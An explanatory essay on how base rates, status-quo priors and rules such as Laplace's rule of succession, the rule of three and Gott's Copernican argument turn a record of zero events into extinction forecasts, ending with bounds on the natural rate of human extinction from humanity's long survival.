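# Base rates and status-quo priors in forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes

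## What a base-rate forecast is and what it assumes

A base-rate forecast takes the probability of an event from how often events of that kind have happened before. Insurers price car policies this way, and doctors do something similar when they tell a patient how most people with the same diagnosis have fared. A forecaster estimating the probability of human extinction by 2100 has no past human extinctions to count. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, still gave estimates, with a median of 1% among generalist forecasters with strong records and 6% among specialists. To make any such estimate, a forecaster has to choose what to count in place of extinctions and judge how far the past still applies.

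### The terms

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a chosen set of past cases, called the *reference class*. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) uses the example of a publisher forecasting sales of a new novel. The base rate could be the share of earlier novels that sold more than 15,000 copies, but the publisher has to choose which books to count. The reference class could be the author's other books, books on the same topic, or hard-cover novels in general. The widest class has the most data but combines very different books. The author's own books are most like the new one, but it could easily sell outside their range. Kahneman and Tversky lean towards books on the same topic as a compromise, though they give no formula for choosing.

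A publisher who starts from the sales figures takes the *outside view*. Taking the *inside view* means forecasting from the causes at work in the case itself, such as the plot, the author's name and the marketing plan.

A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a hypothesis before counting some piece of evidence. If 1 in 200 patients with a certain cough has pneumonia, a doctor may start at 1 in 200 and then look at the X-ray. This prior is a base rate, but Kahneman and Tversky warn against using the two words interchangeably, as people often do. A base rate is a kind of data, while a prior can also come from a theory or a hunch. The distinction matters for extinction, where a forecaster needs a prior and may have no base rate to supply it.

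*Likelihood* is how probable a hypothesis makes the evidence. Suppose it rains one night in five, rain always wets the street, and a cleaning truck wets it on one dry night in ten. A wet street in the morning is then ten times as probable if it rained as if it did not. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability, says to multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of rain were 1 to 4. They become 10 to 4, or about 71%.

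The last term is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. If a working boiler has a constant 5% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting five more years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. In general, the chance of getting through n years at a constant hazard h is (1 − h)ⁿ. Real boilers wear out, so their hazard rises with age and the formula overstates their chance of lasting.

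### Where the outside view comes from

Kahneman and Tversky wrote their report for the US Defense Department's research agency and published a version of it in 1979. They argued that people who have information about both a case and similar cases rely on what they know about the case and neglect the rest. For example, scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take despite a history of missed deadlines, an error Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy. This happens partly because setbacks that are each unlikely can be likely in combination. A building goes up on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If there are ten independent possible setbacks, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is 40%. A forecaster using an "external approach" skips the list of setbacks and asks how long such projects usually take.

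The procedure Kahneman and Tversky recommend starts with the inside view and moves it toward the average for the class. Say an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, where the average for its class is 4,000. The analyst asks how often the editor could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more, and the editor says 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough index of predictability. The corrected forecast adds that fraction of the gap to the class average, which gives 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. An editor who could do no better than a coin flip would get an index of zero and should forecast 4,000 for every book in the class. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet tested the procedure systematically.

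Two of their remarks apply to extinction. First, they accept that some problems are "essentially unique", with little or no relevant base-rate data, such as forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. For these, they say, the expert must rely on the particulars alone. Second, changing the question sometimes helps. Nobody can sensibly compare the costs of development projects in different technologies, but their percentage overruns are comparable. Attempts to find a base rate for extinction also change the question when they count something other than extinctions.

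They also concede that their method will hardly ever predict an outcome beyond everything previously observed. They reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly flagging many ordinary ones. The reply works well for single best guesses, such as a sales figure, but less well for probabilities, because a forecaster can give extinction a 1% chance without predicting it. The forecaster still needs a basis for the 1%, which the range of past outcomes does not provide.

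Kahneman later applied the idea to organisations with the economist Dan Lovallo. Their paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, and that this inside view makes their forecasts too optimistic by tying them to plans and scenarios. Kahneman had seen this himself in 1976, as a member of a team writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. About a year into the project, he asked everyone to write down how many months the work still needed. A colleague then compared the team with others that had tried the same thing and reached a far more pessimistic forecast, which proved strikingly accurate. The story has greatly improved the outside view's reputation, but Kahneman, in McKinsey Quarterly, calls the accuracy "surely a fluke" and no evidence for the method. He claims only that the outside view,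 with a properly chosen reference class, shows roughly where the answer lies.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people now use the two terms in several related senses, and that Daniel Kokotajlo proposed in 2021 replacing both with less ambiguous ones. The original sense, forecasting from a reference class, is the one that matters for base rates.

### How much it helps on ordinary questions

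The best test so far comes from the Good Judgment Project, a university-based team that competed in four forecasting tournaments for the US intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year there were 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, and the team's volunteers gave probabilities for some of them. The team randomly assigned volunteers to receive either no training or a course of less than an hour that included lessons on base rates and reference classes.

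*The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, counted as 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't. In the paper's example, a forecaster gives 75% to one of two outcomes, and that outcome occurs. The score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

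In the first year, untrained forecasters had an average score of 0.42 and those with the probability training had 0.38, an improvement of 10%. The improvements in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%. The effects of this hour of training are real but fairly small.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, a separate group learned to question assumptions, trace causes and imagine best and worst cases. This approach is much closer to the inside view, and the group improved by 11%. The team merged the two courses from the second year on, so the later gains reflect the combined training. The evidence specific to base rates comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in each explanation they wrote. The 580 explanations that cited comparison classes had an average score of 0.17, compared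 with 0.42 for all explanations that cited any principle (lower is better). Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better accuracy, but this is a correlation, and better forecasters may have ticked that box more often.

The team took the result as support for using the outside view even on questions that some sceptics consider one of a kind, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2014. That seems reasonable up to a point. Greece had never left the eurozone, but other countries had left currency unions, and the question had a deadline and an answer. For extinction, nobody has a set of scored forecasts to learn from. Such feedback appears to matter. Kahneman and Tversky cite studies in which people's 98% ranges for an unknown quantity missed the true value more than a quarter of the time. Weather forecasters, who often see similar conditions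 and soon learn how each forecast turned out, did not show this overconfidence.

### Frequencies, status-quo priors and normalcy bias

A frequency estimate is the number of times an event has occurred divided by the number of trials. Human extinction has never occurred, so its frequency estimate is zero no matter how many years are counted, but nobody should take that as the probability of extinction.

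A *status-quo prior* assigns most of the probability to things continuing as they have. It need not be based on a count of past changes. For example, a commuter who expects next month's timetable to match this month's has probably never counted how often the timetable changes. Such a prior can be well or badly founded, and evidence can change it.

Disaster researchers use the term *normalcy bias* for the tendency to discount signs of danger because one has never been through a disaster, or came through one unharmed. *Freezing-Rain Experience and Household Preparedness* recounts a study of aftershock warnings following the Loma Prieta earthquake in California, in which residents spared by the first shock tended to conclude that later ones would spare them too. *Relationship Between Disaster Prevention Weather Information and Residents’ Awareness* (2026) reports that in Japan the bias remains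 a significant barrier to action on heavy-rain warnings, even though the forecasts have improved. In the interviews behind *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods*, one citizen who had planned to go up to the roof recalled that "we had never seen such a flood in our lives." For the same reason, managers kept offices open and put down sandbags, which other people could take as a sign that the danger was not serious.

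In a hypothetical town, the chance of a flood in a given week is 1%, and the authorities issue a warning before 80% of floods and in 4% of the weeks without one. A warning is therefore twenty times as likely when a flood is coming as when one isn't, and it raises the chance of a flood from 1% to about 17%. A resident who hears the warning and still thinks a flood is unlikely is right, but one who still puts the chance at 1% has ignored the evidence. A resident who puts it at 17% and refuses to leave has estimated the risk correctly but may be making a poor decision.

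Normalcy bias is easier to diagnose after a disaster. Researchers interview people who disbelieved a warning before a flood that came, but rarely those who ignored a warning and stayed dry. The interviewees also blamed earlier false warnings for their disbelief, and repeated false alarms should lower trust in the next warning. Someone who expected things to go on as before therefore shows normalcy bias only if they failed to weigh a sign they should have weighed. People can also make the opposite error. *High impact low probability events*, a review of the research, finds that people often neglect such events beforehand and overestimate them after a catastrophe.

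### Why experience misleads about rare events

Even someone who weighs experience fairly can underestimate the probability of a rare event, because a short run of experience usually contains too few such events. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each press drew a sample payoff. They could press each button as often as they liked before choosing one to play for money.

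In one problem, participants chose between a sure 3 points and a 10% chance of 32 points. Among those who read the odds, 48% took the gamble, compared with 20% of those who sampled outcomes instead. The samplers had mostly stopped early, with a median of 15 draws across all the problems, and 18 of the 25 who faced this problem never saw the 32. Over the whole experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied.

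We would expect this from chance alone. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, the expected number of prizes per person is two. About 285 people will see exactly two, 392 will see one or none, and 323 will see three or more. The average rate across everyone is correct, but more people see a rate that is too low than one that is too high, and the imbalance grows as the event gets rarer.

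Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error fully explains why people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Hertwig and colleagues found that the later half of a person's draws predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%, so people seem to give extra weight to recent draws, which seldom include a rare event. Fox and Hadar replied in 2006 that sampling error explains the gap, but Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that it does not explain all of it. The dispute hardly matters for base rates, since sampling error would affect even a perfect reasoner. The experiments also counted events with up to a 20% chance as rare, and extinction is far rarer than that.

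If an event has an independent 1% chance of happening each year, the probability of 50 years without it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Such a record would therefore be unsurprising, yet if the 1% rate lasted, the event would have a 53% chance of happening within the next 75 years. At a rate of 0.1% a year, the probability of 50 years without the event is 95%. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.6, so the record is weak evidence for the lower rate.

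### What the forecast takes for granted

Base-rate forecasts are more accurate when they use longer records, provided that three assumptions hold. An insurer who prices fire cover from the last decade's claims relies on all three.

A base-rate forecast assumes that its cases are alike in whatever affects the outcome. The rate of fires in brick houses is a poor guide to the risk for a thatched cottage. For human extinction, it isn't obvious which cases to use. They could be years of human history, mammal species or past civilisations, and these classes give very different answers.

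The hazard must also have stayed the same, or have changed in a way the forecaster can allow for. If half the street has since installed faulty wiring, even a large number of old claims will understate the danger. Kahneman and Tversky suggest adjusting the present distribution for its long-term trend, which works when there is a trend to measure. Humans have lived with asteroids throughout their history but with nuclear weapons only since 1945, so the long historical record is useful evidence about the danger from asteroids and almost no evidence about the danger from nuclear weapons.

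Finally, the record must be a fair sample of what could have happened. Suppose the worst fires kill the owners and nobody files a claim. The insurer's files will then underrepresent deadly fires, no matter how many years they cover. Human history has an extreme form of this gap, since no one could have survived to record a human extinction. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes the risk look lower than it is, an effect called the anthropic shadow.

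## How a record with no events becomes a probability

Humans have lived with nuclear weapons since 1945, 81 years, without going extinct. A forecaster who wants the probability of extinction by 2100 has to project that record over another 74 years. The observed frequency, zero in 81, can't be the forecast, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. The forecaster could then never raise the estimate, even after a nuclear attack with a thousand warheads.

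Statisticians call estimating a risk from a record with no events a zero-numerator problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives everyday examples, such as a surgeon's perfect record or an airline that has never had a fatality. In one sense, zero is the best-fitting estimate of the risk, because it makes a clean record more probable than any other value would. But few patients would conclude that the surgeon cannot make a mistake. To reach any other estimate, a forecaster has to combine the record with other information or assumptions.

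### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable the next sunrise is to someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same each day but unknown, and that before any observations every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, he calculated from 5,000 years of sunrises that the odds were about 1.8 million to one in favor of another.

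To apply his method to extinction, treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance p of extinction. If p were known, the chance of n years without the event would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Since it is unknown, average over all its possible values:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

The same calculation for n + m years gives 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance of m more years without the event, given n already: (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event is whatever remains:

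P(at least one event in the next m trials) = m/(n + m + 1)

With n = 81 and m = 74, the answer is 74/156, or about 47%.

For the next year alone, the rule gives 1/83, or 1.2%. This is equivalent to adding two imaginary years to the record, one with an extinction and one without, and taking the frequency of extinctions. Compounding 1.2% over 74 years would give 59%, but the rule gives less because each year without an extinction lowers the estimate for the next.

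*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) cites a forecast in which the group Samotsvety applied this rule to a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO.

### What the prior contributes

Hardly anyone believes the 47%. It is so high because the rule starts from an absurd prior. Applied in 1945, with no record at all, the rule gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first year and an 81/82, or 99%, chance by 2026. Eighty-one years without extinction make a large difference, but they only lower a near-certainty to roughly even odds. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, makes the same complaint about forecasts of new technology. Applied to artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, the rule implies that researchers had a 91% chance of building it in their first ten years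 of trying.

A uniform prior makes the annual chance of extinction as likely to be above 50% as below, so it is less neutral than it looks. As *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* points out, it gives a chance between 0 and 0.0001 the same probability as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Before any evidence, the probability that the annual chance is below 1 in 10,000 is therefore 1 in 10,000. After 81 years without extinction, it is still under 1%.

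The choice of a year as the trial also matters. Sevilla and Erdil illustrate this with two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. Her assistant counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They apply the same rule to the same data but start from different priors. Before seeing any data, she would have given a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and he would have given it 1/11.

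With trials of L years, Laplace's formula gives an extinction probability of 74/(155 + L). This is 45% for trials of a decade and about 29% for trials of a century. Counting in centuries means assuming an average extinction risk of 50% per century before seeing the record, while counting in years means assuming 50% per year. The lower figure is more believable, but the 81-year record gives no reason to prefer centuries to years.

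Another standard choice is *Jeffreys' prior*, named after Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on chances near 0 and near 1. Its density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). Davidson explains the idea behind it as that many events are either almost certain to happen or almost certain not to. In place of Laplace's two imaginary years it adds half a year with an extinction and half a year without. With annual trials the chance of at least one event is close to

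1 − √(n/(n + m)) = 1 − √(81/155)

or about 28%. That sounds more reasonable than 47%, yet this prior also gives a 50% chance of extinction in the first year, and it would have made extinction by 2026 about 94% likely.

Half an imaginary event is not a natural stopping place either. With a tenth of one on each side, the forecast for 2100 falls to about 6%, and smaller fractions can bring it as close to zero as anyone likes. Winkler and colleagues found the same with medical data, where several priors with a reputation for being uninformative gave very different results, and they conclude that nobody can call such an analysis objective. These priors matter a great deal when there are no events, although in most problems they hardly affect the result because the data soon outweigh them.

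The biologist J. B. S. Haldane gave some prior probability to the event never happening. Arbital makes a similar point about the sun, arguing that even in Laplace's day "the sun always rises" deserved more prior weight than any particular frequency between 0 and 1. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* describes a version of the rule in which the chance of an event in the next trial, after n trials without one, falls to 1/(n + 2)². Putting half the prior on "never" and spreading the other half uniformly gives the same result. For extinction by 2100, this gives 0.6%. The record lowers the forecast so much because survival to 2026 was very unlikely under the uniform half of the prior but certain under "never". But few people think the risk of extinction is exactly zero, and the forecast depends heavily on giving that possibility a prior probability of 50%.

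### The rule of three

Doctors often avoid choosing a prior by giving an upper bound. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the usual shortcut in 1983, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If n patients have had a treatment and none has had a certain complication, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. To derive it, look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

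(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, taking logarithms gives np ≈ 3.0, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule for samples of more than 30 and urges surgeons to remember it when they read reports of operations with no complications. For 81 years without extinction, the bound is 3/81, or 3.7% a year.

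If the annual risk had been above 3.7%, there would have been less than a 5% chance of 81 years without an event. But the rule gives no way to choose among risks below that bound, such as 1%, 0.001% and zero. Using 3.7% as the estimate would give a 94% chance of extinction by 2100, twice Laplace's figure. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that when people combine several such bounds as if they were estimates, the pessimism compounds well beyond the stated 5%.

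The bound isn't always cautious, either. Smith, who co-wrote the zero-numerator paper, had a newborn daughter, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders. About 13,000 babies before her had correctly tested negative. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000, so the chance that Casey had it depended on how often the test gave false positives, and nobody had yet seen one. Using the rule of three for the false-positive rate gives a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. This is a low estimate of her risk, because the rule sets the false-positive rate high, which makes a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. Winkler and colleagues instead consulted medical experts to form a prior, updated it on the 13,000 results, and used the average, a false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000. This gave 5.3%, almost three times as high.

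### Removing the unit of time

Sevilla and Erdil set out to make a forecast that doesn't depend on whether someone counts time in months or centuries. They replace trials with a constant hazard rate in continuous time and use a prior proportional to 1/rate. This prior gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight, so a hazard between 0.1% and 1% a year is as likely as one between 1% and 10%, and changing the unit of time doesn't affect it.

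Unfortunately the weights add up to infinity, because there is no limit to how low or how high the rate can go. Once at least one event has occurred, Bayes' theorem still gives a sensible answer. With none, the formula gives a 100% chance that nothing will ever happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one imaginary event. After T years without a real one, the chance of at least one in the next t years becomes

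t/(T + t)

which for extinction is 74/155, or 48%. They reach the same formula by dividing the record into ever shorter trials and applying Laplace's rule to them, so it is no surprise that the answer is slightly higher than the one from annual trials.

The repair resolves the disagreement between the seismologists, but the estimates are still pessimistic. In 1946, with one year on the record, the formula would have given an even chance of extinction within the following year. Sevilla and Erdil acknowledge that the rule offers poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and that it isn't appropriate when the record is much shorter than the forecast period. The second problem has mostly gone away, since the record is now 81 years long and the forecast period is 74. The first remains unless the forecaster has no reason to think that extinction is hard to bring about.

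### Gott's argument from past duration

The physicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula without mentioning hazards or imaginary events. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. There was then a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall in the middle half of its existence, when its remaining life would be between a third of its current age and three times that age. As Gott tells it, he predicted to a friend that there was a 50% chance the Wall would last another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

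*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, *Nature*, 1993) applies the principle that observers should not assume they occupy a special position. By this reasoning, the chance that something will last for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y), and with 95% confidence its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. If the count starts in 1945, 81 years ago, humanity's chance of lasting another 74 years is 81/155, which leaves a 48% chance of extinction by 2100. If it starts with the origin of the species some 200,000 years ago, the chance of extinction by 2100 falls to 0.04%.

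Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that the argument works only while the age is unknown. About half of all living dogs are in the first half of their lives, so a randomly chosen dog has a 50% chance of living to twice its present age. Once the forecaster knows that the dog is 14, the forecast depends on how long dogs live. The forecaster should then discard the lifespans that the dog has already exceeded and leave the rest of the prior unchanged.

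To challenge Gott's formula, Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and found six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each that it would not reach twice its age, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour. Gott declined, saying "I don't do bets." By mid-2008 all six dogs had died. The formula also gives a one-month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying by the next day.

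Gott tested his method on the 313 world leaders in power on a single day in 1993, and *Space Longevity* reports that his 95% intervals held for 94.55% of them. Caves's objection also applies here. In any large group picked without regard to how long its members have lasted, about 95% will be in the middle 95% of their run, and we can infer little from the group's success rate about a leader in the first week or the thirtieth year of the job.

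Monton and Kierland (2006) defend the argument in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*. They reply that Gott never meant it for cases where people know something about lifespans, so the dogs and the baby are not counterexamples. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and sees two of them, one that has been spouting for minutes and another for years. Most people would be more surprised to see the second one stop. Monton had earlier called the reasoning self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001), but he later decided that it was mostly right.

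The philosopher Elliott Sober thinks that people without data on lifespans should collect some before predicting anything. Monton and Kierland reply that sometimes there are no data to collect, which is a fair point about extinction.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Caves shows that the formula follows from one prior, in which the probability of a total duration T is proportional to 1/T², and he calls it the best bet for anyone who can't identify any relevant time scale. So a forecaster who assumes that the present is not a special moment still needs a prior. Someone forecasting extinction seems unlikely to be as ignorant as the visitor among the geysers. People know roughly how many nuclear weapons exist and something about what a war would do, and the forecast should include that knowledge, however incomplete.

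### Priors from similar cases

Winkler and colleagues recommend including such knowledge openly in the prior. In one of their examples, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent for medical imaging, and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, but the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. They use a prior with that rate as its average and a 95% chance that the new agent is less than five times as risky as the old one. After the 167 cases without a serious reaction, the next patient's chance of one is 0.022%.

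Davidson does something similar for events with no direct predecessor. His forecaster chooses the probability of the event in the first trial, 1/N, by looking at several reference classes and weighing them by relevance. The forecaster also chooses a number of imaginary events, which determines how fast the estimate falls as quiet trials accumulate. Starting from 1 in 100, fifty trials without the event lower the estimate to 1 in 150 with one imaginary event, to 1 in 600 with a tenth of one, and only to 1 in 105 with ten. Davidson prefers values between a half and one. With one, the chance of at least one event in the next m trials is

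m/(n + m + N − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case N = 2. Using centuries as trials has almost the same effect as setting N at 100, so the choice of unit also changes the prior.

The table applies these priors to extinction, first as they would have stood in 1945 and then after 81 quiet years.

| Prior | Chance in 1945 of extinction by 2026 | Chance in 2026 of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
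| Uniform, annual trials | 99% | 47% |
| Jeffreys', annual trials | 94% | 28% |
| Uniform, century trials | 45% | 29% |
| Half on "never", half uniform, annual trials | 49% | 0.6% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 1,000 | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| First-year chance of 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

Only the last two rows start without a large chance of extinction within a lifetime, and the record barely changes them. With a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000, the risk over 74 years would be 6.9% with no record and is 6.4% with it. The data had more effect for the contrast agent because that prior counted as much as only 28 patients, and 167 real ones followed. A prior with a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000 counts as much as 1,000 years, while the record covers 81.

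The drawback of this approach is that the forecaster has to choose N. Davidson used four reference classes to forecast AGI, including the goals of ambitious scientific fields and the time mathematicians take to settle famous conjectures. He calls all the resulting arguments fairly weak and accepts that a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. He could at least look at past inventions and proofs, whereas a forecaster of human extinction has no past case of the event itself and has to argue about what resembles it.

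The 81-year record without extinction does little to settle the disagreement between the two groups in the XPT. In Davidson's formula, the generalists' median of 1% by 2100 corresponds to a first-year chance of about 1 in 7,200, and the specialists' 6% to about 1 in 1,100. Survival for 81 years was 99% likely under the first prior and 93% likely under the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in the generalists' favour. That ratio would reach three to one after about 3,900 years without extinction.

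## What human survival says about natural extinction

Asteroids and supervolcanoes threatened humans long before 1945, so forecasters of natural extinction have far more than 81 years of evidence. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) give the most detailed analysis of this longer record in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. Because *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, they conclude that the annual chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

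Humanity's 200,000 years of survival are evidence about all natural hazards together, including any that nobody has discovered. Adding up the risks from known hazards would leave those out. With a record this long, even a very pessimistic prior gives a low forecast. The uniform prior that gave a 47% chance of extinction by 2100 on the 81-year record gives 0.037% on this one.

### How the bounds follow

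The model has one unknown, a constant hazard rate μ. The chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

For small rates, this is nearly the same as the (1 − h)ⁿ formula for the boiler. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues justify the constant rate by citing fossil studies of many groups of organisms, where a constant rate fits the data well. If the rate has varied, the formula gives a bound on its average over the whole period.

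At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 2 in a billion. At 1 in 100 million a year, it is 99.8%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take the lower rate as a baseline and ask how high the rate must be for the record to become ten times less probable than at the baseline. To a close approximation, the answer solves

e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1

which gives μ = 2.3/200,000, or 1 in 87,000. At that rate, the *relative likelihood* is 0.1. For a relative likelihood of one in a million, 13.8 replaces 2.3 and the bound is about 1 in 14,000. The rule of three comes from the same equation with 0.05 on the right, and it would give 1 in 67,000.

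The bounds get tighter if the count starts earlier. The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils in Ethiopia. A fossil from Morocco is about 315,000 years old, though its skull may be more primitive in shape. The count could also start when our ancestors split from the Neanderthals, or with the first members of the genus *Homo*.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Annual bound, relative likelihood 0.1 | Same bound over 74 years | Annual bound, relative likelihood one in a million | Same bound over 74 years |
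|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 0.085% | 1 in 14,000 | 0.5% |
| Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 0.054% | 1 in 23,000 | 0.3% |
| Split from Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 0.029% | 1 in 43,000 | 0.2% |
| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 0.0085% | 1 in 140,000 | 0.05% |

Errors in the dates have little effect on the bound, because it changes only in proportion to the length of the record. The Moroccan date could be off by 34,000 years, which would move its bounds by about 11%.

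The 1-in-870,000 figure needs more caution. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, and all but one of the several *Homo* species have died out. The survival of the genus is therefore weaker evidence about the risk to a single species, and the bounds from *Homo sapiens* alone are safer to rely on.

### From relative likelihood to probability

A relative likelihood of 0.1 is the ratio of the likelihoods of two rates. It does not mean there is a 10% chance that the true rate is above the bound, because that probability also depends on the prior. With a uniform prior over rates, the chance that the rate is above 1 in 87,000 is in fact 10%. With a prior that gives equal weight to each tenfold range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, it is about 0.6%.

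Suppose a pessimist starts out 90% sure that the rate is 1 in 87,000 and gives the remaining 10% to a rate close to zero. The prior odds are 9 to 1, and the survival record reduces them to 0.9 to 1, so the pessimist should still give the higher rate a 47% chance. The starting belief matters much less for the stricter bound of 1 in 14,000. Someone who starts out 90% sure of that rate should end up giving it a probability of about 9 in a million.

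The bounds are also higher than a reasonable best estimate. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, estimates the annual probability of a failure that has never occurred as 1/(3n), where n is the number of years without one. For 200,000 years of human survival, this gives an extinction probability of 1 in 600,000 a year, or about 0.012% by 2100.

### Comparing humans with other species

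Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model the anthropic shadow and find that its effect is small under most assumptions. They also check the bounds against evidence that depends much less on human survival.

Their highest estimate for mammals is a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, which gives a typical species a 1 in 560,000 chance of dying out each year. *Vertebrates on the brink as indicators of biological annihilation* uses a similar background rate for vertebrates, 2 extinctions per 10,000 species per century, or 1 in 500,000 a year. Another fossil estimate for mammals is 0.4 per million, or 1 in 2.5 million a year. Estimates from the genetic family trees of living species go as low as 0.023 per million, though that method has critics.

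All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000, but the highest is above 1 in 870,000. By that estimate, the tightest bound holds only if our lineage was safer than a typical mammal species. People today may be safer because they live almost everywhere, eat almost anything and number in the billions. But large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with a higher risk of extinction.

Hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct close relatives, are a closer comparison. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median span in the hominin fossil record is 620,000 years, or 970,000 when corrected for gaps in the record. If extinction risk is constant over time, those medians correspond to annual risks of about 1 in 890,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Even these figures may overstate the natural risk, because our ancestors probably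 drove some of the other species to extinction.

Mass extinctions are rarer still. There have been five major ones in the past 541 million years, and including 13 smaller ones brings the rate to about one every 30 million years. Even if every such event killed all humans, mass extinctions would add very little to the risk of human extinction by 2100.

These tests are loose, because the highest mammal rate would conflict with the 1-in-87,000 bound only if it were more than six times higher. But they still make it unlikely that humans have survived a very dangerous world by luck, and they suggest that the natural risk is well below the bound. At the highest mammal rate, the chance of extinction by 2100 is about 0.013%.

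### Impacts and eruptions

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also check whether any single hazard occurs more often than their bounds allow. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Those at least 1 km across hit about once every 500,000 years, which is more often than the bound of 1 in 870,000 per year, but some researchers think they would not cause a global catastrophe. Dangerous supernovae and gamma-ray bursts occur at intervals of 100 million years or more.

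Supervolcanoes are the difficult case. Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, estimate that eruptions of at least a trillion tonnes of material happen about once every 17,000 years, with a 95% interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years. They cite an earlier estimate of 45,000 to 714,000 years. The new rate of 1 in 17,000 per year is slightly below Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious bound of 1 in 14,000, although they write that it exceeds that bound. The interval extends well above the bound, and the new rate is about five times their 1-in-87,000 bound.

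Snyder-Beattie and colleagues do not count this as a refutation, because an eruption of that size would not necessarily kill everyone. The eruption rate and the 1-in-87,000 bound can both be right only if fewer than about one in five such eruptions would do so. That seems easy to accept given the aftermath of the Toba eruption in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, the largest of the past 2 million years. Archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived both before and after it, although some researchers have argued that it nearly wiped out humanity. Climate records from East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, though they average over decades and could miss a short one.

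The best evidence that the Toba eruption did not come close to killing all humans comes from other great apes. An eruption that severe should have hit them hard too, but most of them went through no population collapse at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

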